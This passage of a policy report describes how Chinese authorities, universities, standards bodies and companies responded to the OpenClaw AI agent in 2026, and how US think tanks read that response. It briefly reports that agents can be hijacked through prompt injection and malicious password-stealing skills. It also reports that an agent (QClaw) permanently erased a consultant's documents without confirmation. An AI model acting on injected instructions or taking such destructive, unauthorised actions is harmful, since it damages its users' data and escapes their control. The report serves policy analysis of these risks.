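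That same month, Wuxi proposed up to 5 million yuan for projects that used OpenClaw in manufacturing. A factory could take the money and still follow the advice by keeping the agent in an isolated part of its network, but Wuxi's security conditions, at least in Xinhua's summary, didn't require this.

On Tuesday 17 March, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a safety manual called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the public's slang for running OpenClaw. According to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), the ministry recommended minimal permissions, encryption, activity logs and an isolated environment. It also warned that attackers could use a hijacked agent to commit fraud or spread misinformation. Asia Times adds that the ministry wanted users to treat the agent as a "digital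 employee".

The ministry claimed that lobsters "lack professional maintenance and patching mechanisms", in Asia Times's translation. This is probably true of many individual copies, but it is unfair to OpenClaw's developers, who released updates frequently.

The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. People also forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's alert over 100,000 times on WeChat. Probably only several hundred thousand people in China were using OpenClaw at the time, so many of them must have come across a warning by late March, though these figures don't show whether any of them changed their settings.

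Other agencies warned about narrower uses. In the week of 30 March, a national research centre for industrial control security reported in a bulletin that the patent office saw multiple risks in using OpenClaw to draft patent applications.

### Notices to state workplaces

The workplace notices are harder to reconstruct because the authorities did not publish them. The main source is still Bloomberg's report of 11 March, whose anonymous sources described three levels of restriction:

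- Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing OpenClaw on office devices.
- Some agencies and state-run banks banned certain employees from installing it on office computers, and on personal phones that used the company's network.
- Other notices only required staff to get approval before using it.

Several recipients also had to tell their superiors if they had already installed OpenClaw or related apps, for security checks and possible removal. This was sensible because a ban on new installations would not stop an agent that already has access to an office mailbox.

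The restriction on phones was limited. According to Bloomberg, bank employees could not run OpenClaw on a phone connected to the bank's network, but Bloomberg does not specify whether they could use it on the same phone over a home connection. Only the single-source claim about military families suggests that the authorities extended restrictions to private homes. It isn't clear whether these families had to keep OpenClaw off every device they owned.

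Bloomberg does not identify who issued the notices. heise online's *AI bot hype in China* attributes the advice against installation to CNCERT, citing both CNCERT's post and Bloomberg. The article may confuse CNCERT's public alert with the private notices, because no other account of the alert includes an instruction to state workplaces.

News outlets also disagreed about whether China had banned OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware used "bans" in its headline but wrote in its first sentence that the government had "warned" state enterprises and agencies. Asia Times wrote that authorities had told government bodies, state firms and schools to "avoid" installing it. The accounts differed because, as Bloomberg reported in more detail, some workplaces banned OpenClaw and others required permission, but the government did not ban it nationwide.

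No report mentions a penalty for breaking the workplace rules. An employee who hid an installation would presumably face ordinary workplace discipline, which can be serious in a state bank or ministry. The notices were therefore binding on staff at some workplaces, even without a legal fine.

The notices may have changed little for banks. Bank employees told Liao and Chen that internal networks already strictly limited access to tools like OpenClaw. Some brokerages, which Bloomberg's account doesn't mention, were meanwhile testing the agent for reports and trading research. China's central bank asked the financial sector that week to manage AI in a "proactive yet prudent" way, which left room for such experiments.

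### University rules

AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent* reports more than a dozen university notices between 9 and 12 March. One of the strictest came from Zhuhai College of Science and Technology, in Guangdong province, which banned OpenClaw completely and ordered anyone who had installed it to remove it and wipe its data. NTD's *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* (2026) reports that Nanjing Institute of Technology also ordered its removal from campus systems. NTD, a New York broadcaster founded by Falun Gong practitioners, is strongly hostile to the Chinese government, but such an order would match those of other universities.

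Several institutions let people keep the agent. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences published a security checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, which tells users to close the agent's port to the campus network, set a random access token of at least 32 characters, and keep university passwords and secret research data out of OpenClaw. Shanghai Jian Qiao University also warned about paid installers, comparing hiring one to paying a possible thief to open the door. In the same month, Peking University held a lecture on OpenClaw and a session for people to share how they used it, according to the university's bulletin on its network and IT work.

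This variety suggests that universities mostly made their own decisions. Peking University advertised talks on the agent, which it probably would not have done if Beijing had ordered every campus to remove it. Some notices also came out before CNCERT's alert.

On 27 March, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) told people not to install OpenClaw on machines connected to its network. A university can enforce such a rule by searching its network for exposed copies and disconnecting them, but it usually can't do so beyond the campus network. Hong Kong has its own privacy regulator, which had separately warned about such agents, so CUHK's notice wasn't part of the mainland response.

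### Guidance for users and cloud companies

By late March, the authorities had moved from general alerts to instructions for particular groups. On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China jointly published guidance for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Xinhua, *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers*, 2026). Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026) describes the guidance in more detail.

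Individuals should run the agent on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or in a container, rather than on their everyday work computer. They should also keep sensitive personal data away from it. An office worker who followed this advice would be much safer but would lose many of the agent's uses.

CNCERT and the association asked cloud providers to assess their security, strengthen basic server protection and build in safeguards. This is probably the most useful part of the guidance, because a cloud company can turn on the sandbox for everyone who rents its ready-made version, including beginners who may never find the setting.

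The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, also focused on cloud providers. AI Safety in China reports that AIIA was collecting good practices and testing the providers' security, but gives no results. In early February, before the OpenClaw craze, 13 Chinese companies signed AIIA's safety commitments for agents.

AIIA's later deployment guide, by 魏, 石 and colleagues (2026), contains a checklist for providers and users. Providers should turn off high-risk tools by default, require a person to confirm risky actions, explain the dangers clearly to customers and report security flaws to an MIIT database. Users should keep important logs for at least six months. The guide covers unmodified OpenClaw, customised versions and similar agents that companies build themselves, so it should apply to products such as Tencent's QClaw.

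However, companies check their own compliance, and AIIA sets no penalty for failing to comply. Staff from Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and MiniMax helped write the guide alongside the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. Their knowledge of the products makes the advice practical, but their employers would have to pay for any stricter requirement.

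魏 and colleagues hold individual users directly responsible for their data, their use of the agent and the consequences. That is a heavy burden for users who queued for help because they could not install it. Their guide also lists the general laws that Fergus Ryan's comment in the digest leaves out, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

### Work on standards

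Tom's Hardware reports that on 10 March, CAICT announced it would start trialling standards for trustworthy agents, including OpenClaw, in late March. This standards work, which ASPI mentioned, built on existing plans, because CAICT had already added agents to its AI safety tests on 10 February. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's test results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that many agents on phones and other devices could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

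TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March and made agent safety one of its priorities for the year. On 31 March it released a draft guide for "OpenClaw-type" agents. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) describes measures for every stage from installation to removal, and for cloud security and the supply chain.

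Much of the interest was in "shadow agents", TC260's term for agents that employees install without their employer's approval. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) also opens with them. An employer can't restrict the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about, and the workplace notices had tried to address this by requiring recipients to report existing installations.

TC260's draft guide excludes commercial systems, so it would apply to a programmer who runs the open-source software at home, but apparently not to a company selling a finished agent to beginners. AIIA's voluntary checklist fills some of that gap. TC260's practice guides are also recommendations, so finalising this one would not by itself make it binding.

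The public comment period closed on 15 April, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) still lists the committee as processing the comments.

### Whether the authorities were late

NVDB issued its first warning 29 days before the Tencent event, although Ryan wrote that security warnings had barely kept pace with the craze. SecurityScorecard's figures imply about 16,000 exposed copies in China in February and give 85,000 in mid-March. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but most of the growth clearly came after the warning.

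The authorities were slower to act in the weeks that followed. CNCERT's alert came 33 days after NVDB's notice, and during that time companies turned a tool for enthusiasts into a product for the general public. Then five state bodies issued warnings within eight days. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) interpreted the first as an attempt to cool the craze. Someone who installed the agent on 6 March could easily have missed the technical notice from early February, and would have had to wait until the following week for a prominent warning.

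Warnings to ordinary users were delayed by only a few weeks, but binding rules were delayed longer. Some state workplaces and universities imposed restrictions within days of the craze, but by 31 March no central agency had issued a binding rule on agents for private companies or home users. The Agent Opinions, a central policy document on AI agents, did not follow until May.

Tom's Hardware quotes a similar assessment that Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave Bloomberg in March. She said Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies with "extraordinary speed", but that the adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was "still outpacing them". Her comment gives Ryan's argument the outside support it lacked in the digest, although the quoted remarks also include no figures.

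China had no binding rule on OpenClaw in March 2026, but the software was only four months old at the end of that month. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the lack of a rule in March doesn't mean that China was unusually slow.

Advice may also have changed some people's behaviour without any threat of punishment. In mid-March Cao and Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that "uninstall OpenClaw" was trending on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, after officials, experts and universities had warned about the agent. One seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan to remove it and had completed more than ten jobs. That is a tiny number, and some customers may have wanted it removed because of the bills.

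The authorities could have imposed a binding measure faster by regulating cloud providers instead of every user. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out OpenClaw servers when NVDB issued its first warning. Ordering them to turn on the sandbox and block access to the control panel from the internet would have protected many beginners before the March craze, though not people who installed the agent on their own computers.

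## China's rules for AI agents since May 2026

Fergus Ryan asked at the end of his comment in ASPI's digest what would happen to the ordinary users and private firms that Beijing's restrictions did not cover. Since then, central agencies have issued a policy on AI agents, a security guide and an identity standard, and Chinese companies have signed two pacts. None of these imposes a binding duty on people who run OpenClaw at home, and they add little to the duties small firms already had in March.

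Ryan was right that China usually regulates AI early. His suggestion that these users had "no enforceable guardrails at all" is less convincing, because several general laws already applied to the companies involved.

### China's earlier AI rules

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each technology as problems appear.

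| Subject | In force | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2022 | Services that recommend content | Let users opt out; file with the authorities if the service can sway public opinion |
| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | 2023 | Providers, their technical suppliers and users | Verify users' identities; mark synthetic content |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Providers of services to the public | Lawful training data, content controls, a complaints process |
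| Labels on AI content | September 2025 | AI services and the platforms that distribute their output | Visible labels and hidden identifiers |
| Ethics review | March 2026 | Organisations that research or develop AI | An internal ethics committee; outside experts for high-risk work |

This was early by international standards. The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

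But most of these rules concern what AI systems produce or recommend. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao writes that the earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. An agent that deletes a client's report hasn't produced content for a regulator to label or remove, so China's early start in regulating deepfakes was little help with OpenClaw.

The ethics rules come closest. They require developers to have outside experts review highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk. That might cover an agent that adjusts medical equipment, but probably not one that sorts email.

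### Laws that already applied in March

Three general laws covered OpenClaw from the start: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Legal 500 explains that they apply to any AI system that involves network security, important data or personal information. How much they require depends on who runs the agent.

Cloud hosts have the heaviest duties. The Cybersecurity Law mainly binds "network operators", those who own or manage networks or provide services over them, and Tencent Cloud clearly qualifies. The authorities therefore had a legal basis to act against a host with poor security. But no rule required Tencent to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox or make the agent get approval before deleting a file.

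Publishing a skill that steals passwords is illegal even without a policy on agents, but catching the author is difficult because they may be anonymous and outside China. It is less clear whether a developer has broken the law if their badly written skill exposes a password by accident.

Companies that use the agent have duties too. The law firm Reed Smith warns multinationals that deploying OpenClaw or similar agents in China may expose them to risks under existing law. A small shop that lets OpenClaw read its customers' names and addresses, for example, is handling personal information and has to protect it.

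Home users have the fewest duties. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts people who handle information for personal or household affairs, which should cover someone sorting their own inbox. The generative AI rules bind providers that serve the public, so they wouldn't normally apply to home users either. Home users do benefit from the duties placed on companies. They could complain about Tencent if its QClaw leaked their data, but if they had installed OpenClaw themselves from GitHub, there might be no Chinese company to complain about.

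Users can also sue after something goes wrong. In what Legal 500 calls China's first AI hallucination case, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service and held that a provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court expected providers to take reasonable technical measures and tell users clearly about the system's limits. In a separate defamation case over an AI search tool, a court held that the AI's autonomy did not excuse the platform.

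Both cases were about false text, but the same reasoning might help someone like Luo, the Shanghai consultant whose documents QClaw erased beyond recovery. He would have to show that Tencent had failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as asking for confirmation before permanently deleting files.

China already had enforceable rules in March, but they mostly protected data. No rule covered how much an agent could do without asking, and Ryan's argument would have been stronger if he had pointed to that gap. Legal 500 makes a similar criticism, calling the scattered existing rules "ill-equipped" to deal with users losing control of an agent or to settle who is liable afterwards.

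### The Agent Opinions

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT jointly issued a policy on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (the Agent Opinions). Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported the release.

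The policy promotes agents at least as much as it restricts them. Of the 38 items translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, ten deal with security and governance, while 19 describe uses the government wants to encourage, from crop advice to court paperwork, in support of AI Plus.

The text doesn't mention OpenClaw, although Xinhua illustrated one version of its report with a photograph of the agent running on a phone in Huzhou. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as reasons for the policy. OpenClaw users had complained about all three in the spring.

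**Three classes of decision.** Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. It gives no examples, but the flight to Melbourne can supply some:

- The agent could compare fares by itself.
- It would need authorisation to pay for the ticket.
- Only the user could change the password on the airline account.

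In every case, the user should keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it. The Opinions don't specify whether the developer, the user or a regulator sets the boundaries. Geopolitechs expects product design questions, such as whether an agent may delete files or email customers, to increasingly become regulatory ones.

OpenClaw's documented personal setup doesn't fit this scheme well. Command approval is off unless the user changes the settings, so the agent can make nearly every decision by itself.

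Item 6 requires agents to stay within what the user has authorised, but OpenClaw users grant access by account, so someone who connects a mailbox has arguably authorised the agent to delete every message in it. The requirement would protect users much better if they had to authorise each task separately.

Item 11 sets stricter controls for "sensitive sectors and key industries" than for other sectors. In these sectors, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and recalls. The item doesn't list the sectors. Item 3 supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, and Geopolitechs expects finance, energy and the courts to face strict treatment as well.

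For "daily entertainment and office work", the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, on platforms to set rules, and on the industry to regulate itself.

Recalls would be hard to apply to OpenClaw itself, because nobody can withdraw the copies of its open-source code already on people's laptops. A regulator could order Tencent to withdraw or repair QClaw, which Tencent controls.

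Legal 500 classes the Opinions as a policy document and notes that China still has no dedicated rules for agents. The wording fits that description. Item 8, for example, asks officials to "explore the establishment of an agent security evaluation system" but doesn't require anyone to pass an evaluation. The policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises the view of Wang Xinrui of the law firm Shihui Partners, who sees the intended readers as governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and major platforms, a list that omits households.

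### A home user and a small firm

A retiree in Shenzhen who uses OpenClaw on her laptop for email and shopping would fall in the lightly regulated group. She would have nothing to file and no test to pass, and nobody would check whether she had turned on the sandbox. Self-assessment also means little for someone who needed help installing the program.

Any real improvement has to come from a supplier. If she switches to QClaw, then under the Opinions, Tencent should assess the product and set out each side's rights and responsibilities in a fair user agreement. If she keeps the open-source version, the policy offers her little beyond public education about the risks.

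A shop in Hefei with three staff that runs OpenClaw on a rented server to answer customers and issue refunds would probably count as doing office work, which would put it in the same lightly regulated group. It would have to protect its customers' data, as was already required in March. The Opinions add an expectation that companies will assess their own compliance, but state no penalty for a shop that doesn't. If the owner later used the agent to approve loans, the financial regulator might require filing or testing.

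Inspectors are unlikely to visit the shop anyway. Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society told Domino Theory that Chinese regulators scrutinize big AI firms more closely because compliance costs weigh more heavily on start-ups. He said the government thinks that if the big platforms comply, it "doesn't have to worry about the small potatoes".

That is a sensible use of limited staff. Safer default settings from the Hefei shop's cloud host would protect the shop without its owner doing anything, but the Opinions don't oblige any host to change those settings.

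### Why 15 July is the wrong date

Neither the Agent Opinions nor the official announcement gives a date of effect, though some summaries wrongly state that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. When asked about next steps, the CAC promised only supporting policies, monitoring and adjustments.

The date belongs to the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which cover companion chatbots. These measures are easy to confuse with the rules for AI agents. The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT were among the five agencies that issued the measures, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). On the same day, ByteDance and Alibaba also shut down features in Doubao and Qwen that they called "agents".

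Those agents were very different from OpenClaw. They were customised versions of a chatbot, such as a tutor or companion with a fixed personality, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) in the *South China Morning Post*. The measures apply to services that provide "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude workplace assistants that don't, so they don't cover a copy of OpenClaw that books flights.

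The companion rules show how fast China can regulate when it chooses to. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim measures for the administration of humanised interactive services*, the CAC opened its consultation on 27 December 2025, adopted the measures on 10 April and brought them into force on 15 July, 200 days after the consultation opened.

More than 200 days have passed since the OpenClaw craze, and no comparable binding rule for agents has appeared. This counts somewhat against the idea that officials only needed time to study the tool. Competitive pressure may partly explain the absence of rules, and so may AI Plus, since strict rules would make its adoption target harder to reach. Wang told The Wire China in March that rules for agents might slow development because people would spend time on compliance. Rules for agents are also harder to write, because the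 same software can answer a shop's customers or run a factory. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

### The final security guide

TC260 issued the final version of its agent guide on 1 July, three months after the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The draft left out commercial products such as QClaw, but the final version's title refers to "intelligent agents" in general, so the guide may now cover such products.

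MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) lists four main steps:

1. Assess the agent's security before using it.
2. Harden the system before deployment, which means closing off unnecessary ways in.
3. Keep strict control of the agent's permissions for as long as it runs.
4. Erase all data securely when retiring the agent.

The last step is especially useful now that many people have given up on OpenClaw, because removing the program doesn't necessarily remove its memory files or saved passwords.

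MLex describes the guide as advice for companies. *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, by USITO, a trade group for American technology firms in China, describes it as support for both individuals and organisations. The guide is voluntary, though MLex's summary uses the word "requires".

Voluntary standards can still matter in China because, according to Legal 500, regulators and industry often refer to them when judging whether a company has met its legal duties. If the Hefei shop ignored the guide and then leaked its customers' addresses, it would probably find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The retiree has no such incentive because she would be the main victim of her own mistakes.

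TC260 has since drafted guidance for suppliers. On 29 July it published two more drafts, one on AI browsers and one on how agents interact, with practices for the companies that provide agents, browsers and tools, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026). These practice guidelines would also be non-binding, but they address the companies that choose the default settings.

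### Identity codes for agents

China's market regulator has also published a national standard for connecting agents to each other. Cao (2026) reported on 26 June, in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, that the standard includes a unified identity system for all AI agents. Cao and Legal 500 count seven parts. In *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, Science and Technology Daily reporter 马 counts eight but names seven subjects, including identity codes, identity management and how agents find each other and call tools.

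Under such a system, an agent would carry a code linked to a record of who made or runs it. An airline could check the code before accepting a booking from the agent. If the agent tried to use a stolen card, investigators could trace the agent to its owner. The Wire China mentioned the same idea in March as a way to hold people accountable for the agents they deploy.

This would help most after an incident, or when an agent is deliberately malicious. It would help much less against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its real code, so tracing it leads to the victim. It also wouldn't stop OpenClaw from misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong folder.

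The standard is also voluntary. 马 describes the documents as "guiding", and their GB/Z prefix marks them as technical guidance, whereas mandatory standards have the prefix GB. The Agent Opinions only call for officials to explore building platforms where agents could register. For now, a home copy of OpenClaw can run without a code. Large suppliers may adopt the standard anyway, mainly because it would make their products work together, but also because more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, helped write it.

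### The industry pacts

The Opinions rely on self-regulation for everyday use, and this has so far produced two main agreements. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal information. Its first 31 signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud unit Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

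On 4 November, 20 organisations led by CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, launched a broader convention at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the participants and lists eight commitments. About half concern trust, security, internal governance and user protection. The others cover connecting agents, making them compatible and expanding their use across the economy, which the companies would want to do even without a pact.

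The signatories agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public. Neither report mentions a penalty, an inspection, a deadline or specific promises that outsiders could easily check, such as turning on the sandbox by default.

Still, the pacts apply to the companies that sell hosted agents to beginners, which know that the government may write binding rules if the pacts fail. The Opinions propose a further incentive, a voluntary credit rating in which hiding defects or misleading customers would count against a firm.

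### What regulators have enforced

Chinese regulators have enforced AI rules vigorously in 2026, but mainly those on content. In April, according to Legal 500, the CAC began a national campaign against AI services that had skipped mandatory filing, failed to label their output or spread false information. In June the agency opened a platform where the public can report violations.

By early September, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The published examples include platforms that host AI agents. These platforms were cited for sexual or other material harmful to minors, in places such as agents' profiles and dialogue, not for deleted files or stolen passwords. Mills adds that the CAC penalised two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI,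 for labelling violations. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also identifies labelling as a main driver of the year's enforcement, along with new sector-specific rules.

No public report describes a penalty for an agent's weak security settings, or any penalty under the Agent Opinions. The Opinions don't set penalties, so a regulator would have to impose them under another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

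The campaign may have helped agent users slightly. Xinhua reports that app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo now vet developers more strictly and have rechecked the apps they already listed. These checks could catch a fake OpenClaw app on a phone, but not a malicious skill on ClawHub.

In September, the CAC published version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers agents and open-source models, according to Mills. The previous version wasn't legally binding, and this one probably isn't either.

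A binding rule could come through a general AI law. On 8 May, the same day as the Agent Opinions, the State Council released a work plan that calls for faster progress on comprehensive AI legislation. Legal 500 reports that no official draft is public and that special rules for agents are also possible. Either a general law or special rules could turn the three classes of decision into legal duties for suppliers such as Tencent. People who install open-source agents on their own computers would be much harder to cover.

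## Why the gap matters beyond China

The digest's OpenClaw item makes no explicit geopolitical argument. A reader could build one only from Fergus Ryan's point about competitive pressure or ASPI's remark on how fast Chinese companies can commercialise open-source software. Any larger claim, such as that OpenClaw makes China stronger or Australia less safe, is an inference.

In the same edition, ASPI mentions an article on Chinese-made electric buses in which Jason Van der Schyff and James Corera argue that the main security issue is software updates, remote access and data flows rather than the country of manufacture alone. Such inferences about an agent can be tested in a similar way, by asking who hosts it, who updates it and where its data goes. The answers are very different for OpenClaw on a laptop in Sydney and OpenClaw on a Beijing company's servers, even if the program is the same.

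The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, saw China's fast adoption of OpenClaw as an advantage that the United States should respond to. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also an American think tank, worried about foreigners who use agents hosted by Chinese companies.

### Competition against regulation

Ryan's argument also applies outside China, though he doesn't spell out the comparison. China started regulating AI early and has unusual power over its companies. If it still couldn't put binding limits on OpenClaw before the craze, governments that started later or have less power over companies should expect more trouble.

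The same edition contains some evidence that the pressure isn't unique to China. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten major chatbots, and eight gave guidance that could help teenagers plan violent attacks. Former safety engineers said that competitive pressure had slowed stronger protections. They were talking about companies, but Ryan's argument also depends on governments holding back. In China, AI Plus gives officials a reason to be lenient with agents even without competition.

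Competition can also make agents safer. Caixin reported in March that Chinese companies often isolated OpenClaw in the cloud for security. Hermes Agent, the American rival that later overtook OpenClaw in new GitHub stars, came with a built-in sandbox and approval for dangerous commands, according to 虎嗅网. OpenClaw's developers then caught up without an order from Beijing. Version 2.0 blocks any installation that would put an instance on the public internet without a login, and it keeps passwords out of the text given to the model.

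However, version 2.0 arrived almost six months after the queue in Shenzhen. Customers can see how easy an agent is to install more readily than how well it resists an attack, so companies have more reason to work on installation first. Tencent's QClaw was among the easiest products to use and did worst in the security tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues. Competition seems to have improved security eventually but left beginners exposed in the meantime.

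### Adoption as a Chinese advantage

In an article published after Alibaba released MuleRun on 20 May, the Council on Foreign Relations assumes that if anyone wins the AI race, it will be whoever can adopt the latest AI at scale. The Council argues that China is ahead because its platforms compete fiercely, its officials push every sector to use AI, and its public is keen on technology.

An agent that orders dinner needs access to messages, a shop and a means of payment. Tencent and Alibaba each own all three, so each can connect an agent to them without asking another company. American users of iMessage, Instagram or WhatsApp have to configure OpenClaw's access themselves. In 2021, Chinese regulators campaigned against the "walled gardens" that kept Tencent's and Alibaba's services apart, and the Council thinks regulators could eventually force the two companies to open their services to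 each other's agents.

Besides the March count of instances, the Council cites the shopping site Tmall's report that computer sales rose 40% that month as people bought machines for their agents. In early April, the six models with the highest token use worldwide were all Chinese. In a YouGov poll, 68% of Americans said they distrusted AI acting on their behalf. Steinberger told Bloomberg that some American companies might fire you for using OpenClaw, while many Chinese companies might fire you for not using it.

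The Council recommends products with security built in, open models with independent evaluation under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and more American influence over technical standards, including at the International Telecommunication Union. It doesn't want the United States to copy the installation queues, and it concedes that fast adoption doesn't automatically give China the power to set standards. On this view, American companies could still lead where customers want proof of safety, even if Chinese companies dominate markets where price matters most.

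Much of the Council's evidence measures purchases and installations, though, and shows little about whether the agents were useful. A computer that someone bought in March to run OpenClaw still counts even if it was no longer in use by May. The token rankings come from OpenRouter, which handles only a fraction of the world's token use, as Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in her Taipei Times column.

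The craze also depended on an American model more than the Council suggests. According to 虎嗅网, most OpenClaw users worldwide had been running it on Anthropic's Claude. In April, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw, and many users' costs multiplied. Steinberger later said that tuning OpenClaw so closely to one company's models had been a strategic mistake. The Council treats Anthropic's decision as an example of American firms slowing adoption. The decision also shows how much control a model's supplier has over an agent that is supposedly open to everyone.

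Thorbecke's version of the argument relies less on the crowds. She expected the consumer fad to fade, but thought Chinese AI companies would keep what they gained from it: more demand for tokens after months of price cuts, feedback from messy real tasks, and a start on selling agents to businesses.

### Foreign users of Kimi Claw

Moonshot AI announced Kimi Claw on 15 February 2026, when OpenClaw was 82 days old. It puts OpenClaw inside kimi.com, Moonshot's chatbot website, and runs it on the company's own servers with its own model. ASPI was right about how quickly a Chinese company could turn such software into a product, and Kimi Claw was also open to users outside China.

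IAPS's *Kimi Claw* describes how the Chinese authorities could obtain foreign users' files and messages. An agent sees much of what its owner does on a computer, and with Kimi Claw that information passes through Moonshot. China's National Intelligence Law gives the authorities broad powers to compel Chinese companies and their subsidiaries to provide data. The authorities could use this data for espionage or for influence operations aimed at particular people.

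Moonshot's privacy policy and its "Bring Your Own Claw" feature add to the worry. The policy names a company registered in Singapore as the provider and never mentions China. It also lets Moonshot share user information with affiliates for "internal administration", a term it doesn't define. The feature connects an agent on someone's own computer to Moonshot's service.

The trip to Melbourne shows why IAPS thinks the risk could exceed that of TikTok. Kimi Claw could collect the traveller's itinerary, the sister's email address and anything else in the inbox, whereas TikTok would collect data on which videos the traveller watched. Hosting the agent in the cloud protects the files on a laptop but also allows Moonshot, the host, to see the agent's work. Whether that makes users safer depends on whether they are more worried about losing files or about Moonshot having access to their data.

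IAPS also fears dependence. It lists Moonshot's price as $0.60 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, the 580,000 tokens the model reads to book the flight would cost about $0.35 with Moonshot and $2.90 with Anthropic, before any discount for repeated text. A business that built its work around the cheaper service might find it hard to switch.

IAPS recommends that the US government assess Kimi Claw's data flows, warn the public, support American alternatives and consider banning OpenClaw and Chinese AI services from federal devices. These precautions would take little effort, and there is a good case for keeping government files off the service. But IAPS doesn't say how many foreign users Kimi Claw has or cite any instance of Moonshot handing over anyone's data. Its comparison with TikTok applies only if many people use such services. The malicious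 skills and software flaws described in its memo come from OpenClaw itself, so they would remain if an American company hosted the program.

Nine months later, on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation that found American companies using Chinese AI in a way that avoids most of the surveillance problem. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that the committees accept this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

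The committees found more support for IAPS's other worry. DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The House Homeland Security Committee compares such models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove, although removing Huawei's equipment took years, much longer than DoorDash's estimate. The committee describes the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy, and quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy on combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Outsiders can't check all of this, because the committees drew partly on classified briefings, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

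### Where the readings conflict

| Fact | ASPI | Council on Foreign Relations | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw spread quickly | Enforceable protection lagged behind | China is better at deploying AI | Chinese-hosted agents could spread abroad |
| Chinese agencies issued warnings | They barely kept pace | They were part of a coordinated response | Not discussed |
| Chinese firms made setup easy | The tool reached office workers and retirees | Less friction means more use | Beginners may grant access without understanding it |
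| Chinese models are cheap | Not discussed | China can win price-sensitive markets | Users may become dependent |

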